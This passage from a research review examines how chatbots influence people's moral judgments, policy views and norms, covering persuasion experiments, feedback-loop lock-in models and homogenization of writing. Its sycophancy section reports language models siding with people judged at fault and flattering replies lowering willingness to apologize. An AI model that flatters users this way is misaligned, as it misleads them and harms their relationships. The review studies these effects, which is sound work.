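| Rule-based inclination, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
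| Utilitarian inclination, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian inclination, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in rule-based inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, where d is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. At d = 0.90, a random member of the rule-based chatbot's group would have a stronger rule-based inclination than a random member of the other group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had made no difference.

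Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The difference in rule-based inclination had shrunk by about two fifths, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about 0.1 eight weeks after the discussions. A single follow-up can't show whether the rate is steady, so the effect might equally level off.

### How much Study 1 can show

People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, and the two groups moved in different directions, so the chatbots' arguments almost certainly caused the difference. Practice alone would have moved both groups the same way. Dropout is a small concern, because 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three rounds, and people who disliked their chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

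The size of the effect is harder to interpret because Study 1 had no neutral chatbot or human adviser for comparison. A friend who argued for the same principle through 20 dilemmas might have persuaded people at least as well. The experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people, but not that it does so more than ordinary conversation would.

The follow-up also reused the dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot. Someone convinced about one case could remember her conclusion and repeat it two weeks later without having changed her general outlook. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit such memory effects. That may be true of dilemmas people have only read, but they probably remember a verdict better when they have argued about it. New dilemmas would have tested whether people had absorbed a principle.

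Both chatbots were also built to argue consistently for one side across dilemmas. An ordinary chatbot has leanings too, but it may present both sides or change its answer depending on how the question is worded. The results suggest how much influence a developer could have by giving a chatbot a fixed moral outlook. The unintended influence of today's chatbots is probably smaller.

### From dilemmas to policies

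In Study 2, Lyu and colleagues analyzed the answers of 274 Americans, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Both chatbots shifted people's moral inclinations. Compared with the control group, people who used the rule-based chatbot had a stronger rule-based inclination (d = 0.77), and people who used the utilitarian chatbot had a stronger utilitarian one (d = 0.67). The rule-based chatbot also weakened the utilitarian inclination (d = 0.75), an effect that was small and not statistically significant in Study 1.

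Everyone then read 11 policies that their local government might introduce, on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. They rated their agreement with each policy and their willingness to vote for it from 1 to 7. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot strengthened the rule-based inclination, which in turn lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11, mostly by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

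The policies don't all come from one political side, since people on the left tend to favor abortion rights and people on the right the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to a reluctance to act. People who think in terms of forbidden acts worry more about harm they cause than harm they allow, so voting for a new policy feels riskier to them than leaving things as they are. This is plausible, but every policy in the study was presented as new. If the explanation is right, these people would also have opposed proposals to repeal existing laws.

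The policy results are weaker evidence than the results on dilemmas because they are indirect effects. Lyu and colleagues calculated each one by multiplying how much the chatbot raised the rule-based inclination by how strongly that inclination is associated with a person's view of the policy. The chatbot raised the inclination by 0.63. The indirect effect on agreement with abortion rights was −0.52, which implies that people who scored one unit higher on the inclination rated that policy about 0.8 points lower.

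Only the first of these two numbers comes from random assignment. Someone who grew up in a strict church may be both unwilling to harm one person to save five and opposed to abortion, which would link the two views even if no chatbot could change her mind about abortion. An indirect effect can also be negative even when people who used the chatbot are, on average, no more opposed to a policy than the control group. The simple difference in ratings between the groups is therefore a safer guide to whether talking about dilemmas changes political views.

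Study 2 still lacked a neutral chatbot and a human adviser, and its chatbots were as one-sided as before. It also had no follow-up, so it can't show whether any effect on policy views lasted.

### A neutral chatbot and a human majority

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. For another four, they talked to a neutral chatbot that kept to subjects unrelated to morality.

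When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the control cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing and likeable. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them, but it is a weak sign, because people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

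A larger problem is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people give them a second time, because they are partly due to chance. The control cases are a poor check on this because their average started at about 5.4, so high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this tendency out as the explanation for their results. A more convincing design would randomise the direction of persuasion for each case.

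The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders. This may not be surprising, since it was told to change judgments of immorality, not punishment. But people uphold norms partly through punishment, and someone who comes to see an act as worse may still do nothing about it.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Russian experiment that compared how people conform to AI and to other people. It adapted Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. In this version, 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas. For 12 of the dilemmas, three of the four groups of participants heard answers that most people would reject. One group heard them from six actors on a video call. The other two heard them from what they believed was an AI system, which gave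 one group only the answers and the other a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice.

On an index where a lower number means more conformity, the score was 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that didn't. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that explains itself influences people about as much as a human majority does. They say the index measures distance from answers derived from a control group, which is confusing because people who conformed should have been far from those answers and so had higher scores. The AI also gave reasons while the actors apparently did not, so the result may reflect the influence of reasons more than that of AI. The natural comparison would have been a single person who gave the same reasons.

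### Influence without advice

People can also absorb views from a tool they haven't asked for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and in a survey afterwards. Teng and colleagues cite a more recent study in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on societal issues even though researchers had warned people about the bias.

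Accepting a suggestion saves effort, which explains the change in the text. The change in the survey answers matters more for norms, and it may have happened because people often come to believe what they have just argued for, whoever suggested the argument. Whether social media is good for society is also a milder question than whether to lie to a dying parent.

Repeated interaction with an AI system can strengthen such biases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot had people judge whether a set of faces looked happier or sadder on average. People leaned slightly towards "sad", and an algorithm trained on their answers had a stronger bias in the same direction. New participants who worked with the algorithm came to answer "sad" more often. Glickman and Sharot found no such growth in bias when people interacted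 with other people. The task was mostly about perception, though, and people may resist influence on their moral views more than on their impressions of faces.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

Chatbots often tell people who ask about a quarrel that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

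Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In each experiment, some participants received support for what they had done and the others received disapproval. The table shows how the two groups differed.

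| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the style of the reply nor its label significantly changed these effects, although people rated a reply as less trustworthy when they thought an AI had written it. The replies may also affect what people do. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a supportive one.

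The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Criticism may have caused part of the effect by making people more willing to apologize than they would have been without a chatbot.

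Two of these researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, later worked with others on a comparison of flattering and neutral chatbots, which found little or no effect on how people saw those around them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mentions in a footnote a study of 1,099 people in which one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologize, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does make it more likely that the disapproving chatbot accounted for a good part of the gap.

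Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with a neutral one (5.51 vs. 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others as before and were no less humble about their own opinions.

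### Small effects and effects in the opposite direction

The strongest evidence against a simple story about flattery comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. The moral tasks included sharing money with a stranger, paying into a common pool and dividing a prize between a winner and a loser. People first indicated which way they leaned, then decided alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to be more flattering.

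The ordinary chatbot flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But it moved choices away from that leaning. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone. The effect on moral tasks didn't differ significantly from the effect on other tasks. The more flattering chatbot narrowed the gap less, though it didn't widen it compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

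Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot told people enough they hadn't considered to outweigh its flattery. It made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which supports this explanation. People who began on opposite sides ended up closer together, which is reassuring about polarization but also shows a chatbot reducing one kind of variety. Some of this convergence may come from people learning the same relevant facts.

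These decisions involved small sums and strangers. Someone angry with her brother cares much more about being right, so flattery may work better on her. Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's choices, while Cheng and colleagues mainly measured what people said they were willing to do.

Other experiments found little effect. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots did not change attitudes on four highly polarized political issues, though chatbots instructed to flatter or challenge people sometimes did. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the chatbot's advice also hardly changed what people gave. The largest lasting effects, in Lyu's and Teng's experiments, came from chatbots instructed to push in a particular direction, and were measured on the same cases people had discussed.

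### Whether people pass on what they learned

In all of these experiments, the researchers studied only the people who used the AI. For a norm to evolve, those people also have to influence others who didn't use it. Suppose a chatbot moves a woman's view by one point, and she then discusses the matter with three people, who each move by 0.2 points, or 0.6 points in total. If each of them influences three more people in the same proportion, the next shifts add up to 0.36 points, and the influence eventually dies out. If everyone talked to six people instead, the totals would be 1.2 and then 1.44 points. In this simple model, the influence spreads only if the number of listeners multiplied by the fraction of the speaker's shift that each adopts is greater than one. None of these experiments measured either number.

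A writing assistant can influence readers without first persuading the writer, because readers see the text it has altered. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines this possibility with nine language models that draft or polish social media posts on contested topics, similar to a service LinkedIn already offers.

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development have studied whether people pass on what they learn from machines, but with tasks unrelated to morals. In an experiment published in 2022, people could see and imitate an AI system's solution to a problem, which was counterintuitive but better than the ones people usually find. The institute's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* reports that people imitated this solution, but those who learned from them did not adopt it.

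The same group had more success with a later experiment. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network. Each link added or subtracted points. People tend to avoid losses, but the best strategy was to accept some early to reach links worth 400 points each. Unlike the human players, the machine players practiced on 1,000 networks beforehand and found this strategy.

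Brinkmann and colleagues formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all players in later generations were human. From the second generation on, players saw how well members of the previous generation had scored, chose one to learn from and watched that player's moves. They then solved new networks, so memorizing a path wasn't enough.

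In 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines, at least one person in every later generation used the best strategy. In the other six, people learned it at first but lost it before the end. Only one of the 15 populations without machines found it. By the last generation of the mixed populations, everyone had learned from a machine, directly or through a chain of other people. Between 30% and 50% of the human learners in each generation could also describe the strategy in words. But the mixed populations' advantage shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the fourth.

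Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. It must be hard for people to find by themselves, easy enough for them to learn and teach, and visibly better than what they already do. In their computer simulation, machines made no lasting difference if learners copied someone at random instead of choosing a high scorer.

Moral advice clearly meets only one of these conditions. A rule such as "tell the patient the truth" is easy to teach, but people discovered it long before chatbots existed. In the network game, learners could use scores to pick the right person to copy, but no score shows that telling the truth is better than shielding the patient. Learners can still copy people they admire, follow the majority or imitate families for whom things seem to have gone well, whether or not a chatbot's advice contributed to the outcome.

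## Feedback between users and models: a formal model and evidence from usage

In the experiments on moral advice, influence ran one way, from the chatbot to the person. But companies also train new versions of their chatbots on what users write and which answers they prefer. An opinion that users took from one version can therefore reappear more strongly in the next, although nobody has found a new reason for it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could end in lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and is very hard to displace. They present a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

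### How users and an AI count the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 users and one AI are estimating what percentage of dying patients want to be told they are dying. In every round, each user makes an observation that is right on average but has some random error. Her private estimate is the average of her own observations. She combines it with the AI's opinion into an aggregate belief, giving more weight to whichever has the higher stated precision (the inverse of the variance). The AI sees only these aggregate beliefs, combines them and reports the result to the users.

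If Anna is 70% confident in a claim, the AI's answer already partly reflects her confidence, but she treats it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The AI then treats her extra confidence as new evidence and passes it on to the other 99 users, who make the same mistake.

Let p be the precision of a user's own observations, h the precision she claims for her aggregate belief, and a the precision the AI claims. The users' trust in the AI is λ₂: at 1 they take its claimed precision at face value, and at 0.1 they divide it by ten. The AI's trust in each user is λ₁. N counts everyone including the AI, so there are N − 1 users. If the AI makes no observations of its own,

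h(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ₂a(t) and a(t+1) = (N − 1)λ₁h(t).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

h(t+2) = p(t+2) + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂h(t).

The first term is real evidence, which grows by the same amount each round. The second is earlier confidence fed back through the loop. This second term fades if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, but above 1 it grows exponentially and eventually far outweighs the evidence. With 100 users, the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 0.01, which is reached, for example, with a trust of 0.1 in each direction.

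| Trust in each direction | Loop factor, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | What one unit of confidence becomes after 50 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.00003 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | About 13,800 |

Qiu and colleagues confirmed the threshold numerically with 15 runs at each of three loop factors. At 0.9, the beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0 they also did, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

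The theorem is misprinted. In the printed version, users' private estimates fail to converge on the truth above the threshold. That can't be right, because a private estimate is an average of a user's own observations and converges whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate beliefs, so the correct result is that these converge on the true value with probability zero above the threshold and probability one at or below it.

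### How wrong the users end up

Even with a zero probability of reaching the exact truth, the final belief can be very close to it, since an estimate that is off by a millionth also counts as false. Above the threshold, early observations have the most influence because they have passed through the feedback loop most often. With a trust of 0.11, each pair of rounds counts 1.21 times as much as the next pair. By the model's equations, the final belief is about as accurate as a plain average of 21 rounds, however long the process runs. With 100 users, 21 rounds provide 2,100 observations, so a user who ignored the AI would need 2,100 rounds to reach the same accuracy alone. With a trust of 0.5, the final belief is only about as accurate as an average of one or two rounds.

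Overconfidence is the bigger problem. If patients' wishes changed after round 200, the users would hardly notice, because they no longer give new observations any weight. The model also assumes that users' errors are independent. If they had all read the same misleading article at the start, the loop would preserve that error.

The main model holds trust constant. An appendix extends the result to trust that differs between users and changes slowly. The proof relies on a theorem that requires that influence can pass between every pair of members in the same number of steps. This network doesn't meet that condition, because a user's influence reaches the AI only after an odd number of steps and other users only after an even number. The two-step equation above still supports the conclusion, provided the loop factor stays above 1.

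In both versions, trust doesn't change with experience. A user whose patients keep contradicting the AI will probably trust it less, which could bring the loop factor back below 1. Trust may also shrink as the group grows, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If the AI averages its 100 users' claims instead of adding them up, λ₁ is 0.01 and the loop factor equals λ₂, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

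In the model, users also never talk to each other. If they did, and double-counted what they heard, the threshold would be easier to reach. The general theorem also applies without an AI. If each of a hundred people gives every other person's belief a weight of 0.02, the growth factor is 99 × 0.02, or 1.98, per round. But people who talk may discover that they all got their opinion from the same chatbot, and discount it.

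### What changes when there is no true value

Users can be wrong about the percentage of patients who want to know, but whether a family *ought* to tell is not a quantity they can measure with random error. Applying the model to norms therefore requires replacing the true value with the view each user would reach from her own experience, and letting these views differ.

The same equations describe homogenization when the AI has no leaning of its own and only returns what users told it. With a loop factor g below 1, a user ends up at (1 − g) times her own view plus g times the average view. Suppose Anna's experience puts her at 2 on a scale from 0 (always shield) to 10 (always tell), and the average is 6. With a loop factor of 0.81, she ends up at about 5.2. At or above the threshold, everyone ends up with the same view, and above it early experiences largely determine which one. Nobody is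 mistaken in the original sense, but the townspeople no longer disagree or learn from what happens at deathbeds.

### Whether retraining changes the destination

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) does give the AI a starting point of its own. It models writing style, so it has no true value either. Each writer has a preferred style and gradually settles at (1 − c) times that style plus c times the language model's, where c is how strongly writers conform.

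Suppose Anna would write "died" rather than "passed away" 90% of the time, Ben would do so 50% of the time, and both have a c of 0.5. A language model that starts at 10% affects them as follows.

| Writing assistant | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| One model that never changes | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| One model retrained on both writers equally | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
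| Personal models retrained two thirds on their own user and one third on both | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

The fixed model and the retrained one remove the same amount of variety, but both writers end up at or below 50% with the fixed model. With the retrained one, they stay near their own average because the model's initial leaning fades over time. So feedback from users can correct a shift caused by the model as well as entrench a consensus. Commercial models probably keep more of their initial leaning than the retrained model does, since developers also train them on raters' judgments and written rules.

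When writers differ in how much they conform, the retrained model moves towards those who conform least. If Anna's c is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8, the model ends up writing "died" 82% of the time, which is much closer to Anna's preference than to Ben's. Something similar could happen with moral views. A chatbot that learns from its users would then come to reflect the views of the people least willing to take its advice.

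In Thejaswi and colleagues' simulations, 100 writers with different levels of conformity lost more variety, and lost it faster, with the retrained model than with the fixed one. Part of this difference comes from the measure of variety, which depends on where the writers' styles end up as well as how far apart they are. Variety was three times as high when each personal model learned only from its own user as when it learned only from the whole population.

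Writers may also conform more than is good for the group. Each weighs the reward for fitting in against the loss from giving up her own style and the value she puts on standing out. She ignores that her move towards the norm makes other writers who are moving towards it stand out less. If these three weights are 3, 1 and 2 for everyone, each writer goes halfway to the model's style, although the group would be best off if nobody moved. People who keep an unusual moral view to themselves may harm others in a similar way, because others never hear an alternative they might have learned from.

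Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities from data. In their formal model, writers read only the AI model's suggestions, whereas real writers also learn from colleagues, editors and books.

### Variety as the raw material of improvement

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) study how a loss of variety affects a culture in the long run. They build on Joseph Henrich's 2004 model, in which every learner copies the most skilled person in the group. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but results vary, and in a large enough group someone does better and becomes the next teacher.

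Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues assume that AI makes learners' typical errors smaller but their results more alike. Both effects are stronger when people use AI as a substitute, letting it produce the work, than when they use it as a complement, asking it for suggestions. The table shows this for a hypothetical group of 100 learners with a typical error of 4 points and a spread of results of 1. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, complementary use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution halves both.

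| Everyone in the group uses AI as | Median learner, compared with the teacher | Best learner, compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | −3.6 | +1.2 |
| A complement | −2.9 | +1.7 |
| A substitute | −1.8 | +0.6 |

Substitution gives the typical learner the best result now but slows all later generations. In Zhong and colleagues' runs, complementary users had lower median skill at first but overtook the substituters after 18 generations.

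People choose whom to copy before 18 generations have passed, so substitution takes over in a population where anyone can copy anyone. Complementary use can win if the population consists of groups that mostly learn from their own members, because each group then has time for its results to appear before substitution spreads into it. This required strong boundaries between groups, and in one set of runs complementary use spread only when more than about 90% of learning took place within groups.

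The model is about skills that everyone can rank, so it doesn't predict that moral norms will stop improving. Zhong and colleagues note that Henrich's original model also lacks strong quantitative validation. The distinction between the two uses still applies to norms. A family that lets a chatbot decide adds nothing new to the town's practices, but one that asks it for considerations and then improvises at the bedside might. Strong boundaries between groups would protect cruel norms as well as promising ones.

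### Simulated users who consult an authority

Qiu and colleagues also let language models play the users. A hundred agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline is good for future young people
- whether *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
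- whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

In each round, an agent consulted an "authority", which ran on the same model and had read the group's opinions, and then updated its own. Another model scored every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents ended up bunched near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they had started in two camps, averaging near 0.5.

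The instructions may have produced much of this. They described the authority as an expert, limited opinions to fewer than ten words and told agents to take an unambiguous stance instead of calling the issue complex. An agent that can't express a middle position will end up near one of the extremes. The authority also had to pick one of the existing opinions, whereas the AI in the mathematical model averages them. Picking one tends to eliminate minority opinions.

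It is also unclear whether the agents needed an authority to converge. De Marzo and colleagues' agents usually converged after only seeing one another's opinions. A useful control would be an authority that never learns from the group. Since the agents in the simulation received no new evidence, it can't show whether their agreement would resist such evidence.

### Variety in a year of chatbot conversations

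The usage data come from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year through a separate website. Qiu and colleagues removed conversations that looked automated, had a language model list the concepts in the rest, and arranged these in a tree from general to specific. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

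Their main measure of variety is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. The larger these branches tend to be, the greater the variety. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if that branch always contained 1,000 concepts, 1 if it was always the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts in the messages were identical.

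Over the year, the variety of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, although the direction of the GPT-3.5-turbo trend depended on the measure used. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some increases may reflect people discovering more uses for the models.

A more informative test compares the trend in variety before and after the website switched to a new version of a model. If variety was falling by 1 point a month before a switch and by 3 points a month after it, the switch might account for the extra 2. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches the researchers could test. For two of the switches, the results on other measures were broadly similar. For the third, a GPT-3.5-turbo update, only two of the six measures showed a significant fall, and one pointed upwards.

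Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other differences. After more updates, the same person's concepts were less varied on all six measures, but the effect was significant on only two (p = 0.035 and 0.030), and not on the main one (p = 0.07). The two significant results aren't independent, since both measures group concepts into the same set of topics, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

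Something may well have changed when the model versions changed, but the cause is uncertain, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. A new version can attract different users or handle different tasks. Even if the new model did narrow what people wrote about, that would not show a feedback loop, because a model trained on new encyclopedias could have the same effect as one trained on users' opinions.

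A more basic problem for moral norms is that the measure counts the subjects people raise and ignores the positions they take. A woman who wants help telling her father that he is dying may contribute the same concepts as a woman who wants help hiding it from hers. If every user switched from hiding the news to telling it, the score might not change. The score could also fall sharply if people discussed fewer subjects but disagreed about them as much as ever.

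### More uniform writing

The evidence for homogenization is stronger for writing style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analyzed more than 880,000 texts. Most were Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers used these to track how much the complexity of writing varied from month to month between 2018 and 2024 (2023 for the news).

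After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, variety began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. Among the abstracts it had been falling since 2018, and the decline became almost three times as steep. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that looked machine-written predicted later changes in variety. It did for the abstracts and the stories but not for the news. The result for the stories is fragile, because the test used the previous 20 months of AI use and ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended.

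An experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. The researchers took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their grammar. They summarize the results as a 21–50% reduction in the variance of complexity, but their main table shows a wider range. Variance fell by 16% to 51% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, and rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

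Sourati and colleagues say that the rewriting preserved meaning, since 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites exceeded 0.95. But as with the comparisons of different models' answers, a rewrite can score high and still give different advice.

Rewriting also changed what a text suggests about its author. When programs trained to guess people's traits from their original texts were given rewritten ones, they more often labeled the writer a Democrat, even when the writer was a Republican, and more often attributed strong moral concerns to the writer. This could affect norms if readers make similar inferences and so misjudge which views are common. But the programs were not trained on rewritten text, and nobody checked whether human readers make the same mistakes.

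*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) extends the concern from writing to thinking. It argues that language models differ from earlier tools for storing information because they take part in reasoning and in justifying conclusions. Sourati, who also worked on that paper, told USC Dornsife that people's perspectives and reasoning strategies, as well as their style, become more alike when the same models mediate them.

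That may happen, but uniform style is weak evidence for it. Two sisters could have the same chatbot polish their letters and still disagree about whether they must tell their father bad news. A moral norm can also change completely without any change in style. Wording is more closely tied to morality when it expresses a judgment, as when "we lied to him" becomes "we spared him the news", but a measure of complexity doesn't detect that change.

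### Telling AI-caused change from ordinary change

The decline measured in the computer science abstracts began years before ChatGPT, so simply comparing 2018 with 2024 would attribute too much of it to AI. Sourati and colleagues instead estimated the earlier trend and counted only the additional fall, which is reasonable if that trend would have continued without ChatGPT.

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue in *Technohybridism* that any claim that machines have changed language needs such a baseline. They separate the generation of a phrase from its selection, uptake by people and persistence, and they distinguish a regularity, which is only a recurrent pattern, from a norm. A phrase that chatbots put into thousands of press releases may be a regularity that no person ever adopts.

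Researchers have made most progress with individual words. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and a preprint reporting that words typical of chatbots have become more frequent in unscripted speech. Researchers can use words to trace models' influence because models use some of them far more often than people used to. They can't trace a moral rule this way, because a rule such as "tell him the truth" reads the same whether it came from a chatbot, a doctor or a relative.

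For norms, then, researchers have to rely on comparisons. Suppose the share of families who tell rises from 60% to 72% in a town where many people use chatbots, and from 60% to 67% in a similar town where few do. The first town's rise is 5 points larger, which is an estimate of AI's effect, and its other 7 points seem to be ordinary change. But if people in the second town read posts that chatbots wrote for people in the first, AI also caused some of the 7. If the first town has younger residents, AI may have caused less than 5.

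Sudden changes that coincide with model updates are easier to separate from ordinary trends, which don't follow a company's release schedule. But norms usually spread slowly from person to person, so an update could shift a norm over ten years without a visible break at any date.

Comparing users of different models can also help separate a chatbot's influence from general trends. If two chatbots lean in opposite directions on whether to tell people they are dying, a general trend such as rising education should shift both groups of users the same way, while the chatbots' influence should make their views diverge. But people choose their chatbots, so the comparison is reliable only if users are assigned to them at random. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such experiments, though outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

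Isolating the effect of the feedback loop requires one more comparison, between communities that use a model that never changes and communities that use one that learns from their own conversations. If both groups changed in the same way, the loop would have added nothing to the model's influence. Researchers would need to record which views each community ended up with and how varied those views were.

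## Whether AI influence undermines appeals to moral convergence

If researchers ran these comparisons and found that chatbots had moved several countries towards telling dying patients the truth, those countries would agree more than before. People often treat such agreement as a sign that a norm is right, or at least as a fair basis for rules that apply to everyone. Some would also use it to decide what AI systems should aim at, but it is an odd guide for that purpose if AI helped to produce it.

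### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Agreement that people reach under good conditions has authority. It is evidence that a norm is right, or it makes acting on the norm legitimate.
2. Where a population's norms end up depends on the path they take, including where people start and whom they listen to.
3. AI systems now influence that path.
4. The endpoint therefore partly reflects how developers built and trained those systems.
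5. Anyone who uses the endpoint to decide what AI systems should aim at is reasoning in a circle, because part of what they are consulting is the developers' earlier choices.

Suppose a company's chatbot favors telling, and over twenty years support for telling rises from 60% to 80%. The company cites this rise as a reason to keep the chatbot as it is. That argument is circular to the extent that the chatbot caused the rise. The company has a decent point if support would have reached 78% anyway, but if support would have stayed at 60%, the company is citing the effect of its own earlier decision.

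Step 2 doesn't hold for every population. In the earlier example of an attractor, the town ended up at 75% wherever it started. But AI can also change the process itself. If a rewriting tool made listeners equally likely to switch in either direction, the same town would settle at 50%. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the endpoint depends on something AI affects.

Step 3 relies mostly on experiments with individuals, and none of them shows that AI changed a whole society's moral norm. Even if every step is correct, the norm that people agreed on might still be right. The argument only makes their agreement weaker evidence for the norm.

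### Two communities and one AI system

A small model with invented numbers shows how a steady influence can affect an endpoint. Let x be the percentage of a community that supports telling. In every round, x changes by

a(m − x) + b(c − x).

Here m is the level of support towards which the AI's leaning pulls people, and c is the level towards which local tradition pulls them. The strengths of these pulls are a and b. Support stops changing when the pulls cancel out, at

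(am + bc)/(a + b).

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.15, the AI has a quarter of the total pull. The table shows where two communities with different traditions end up if the AI pulls both towards 60.

| Situation | Tradition at 20 | Tradition at 80 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| AI with a fixed leaning | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| AI that moves halfway to the community's current view | about 26 | about 77 | about 51 |
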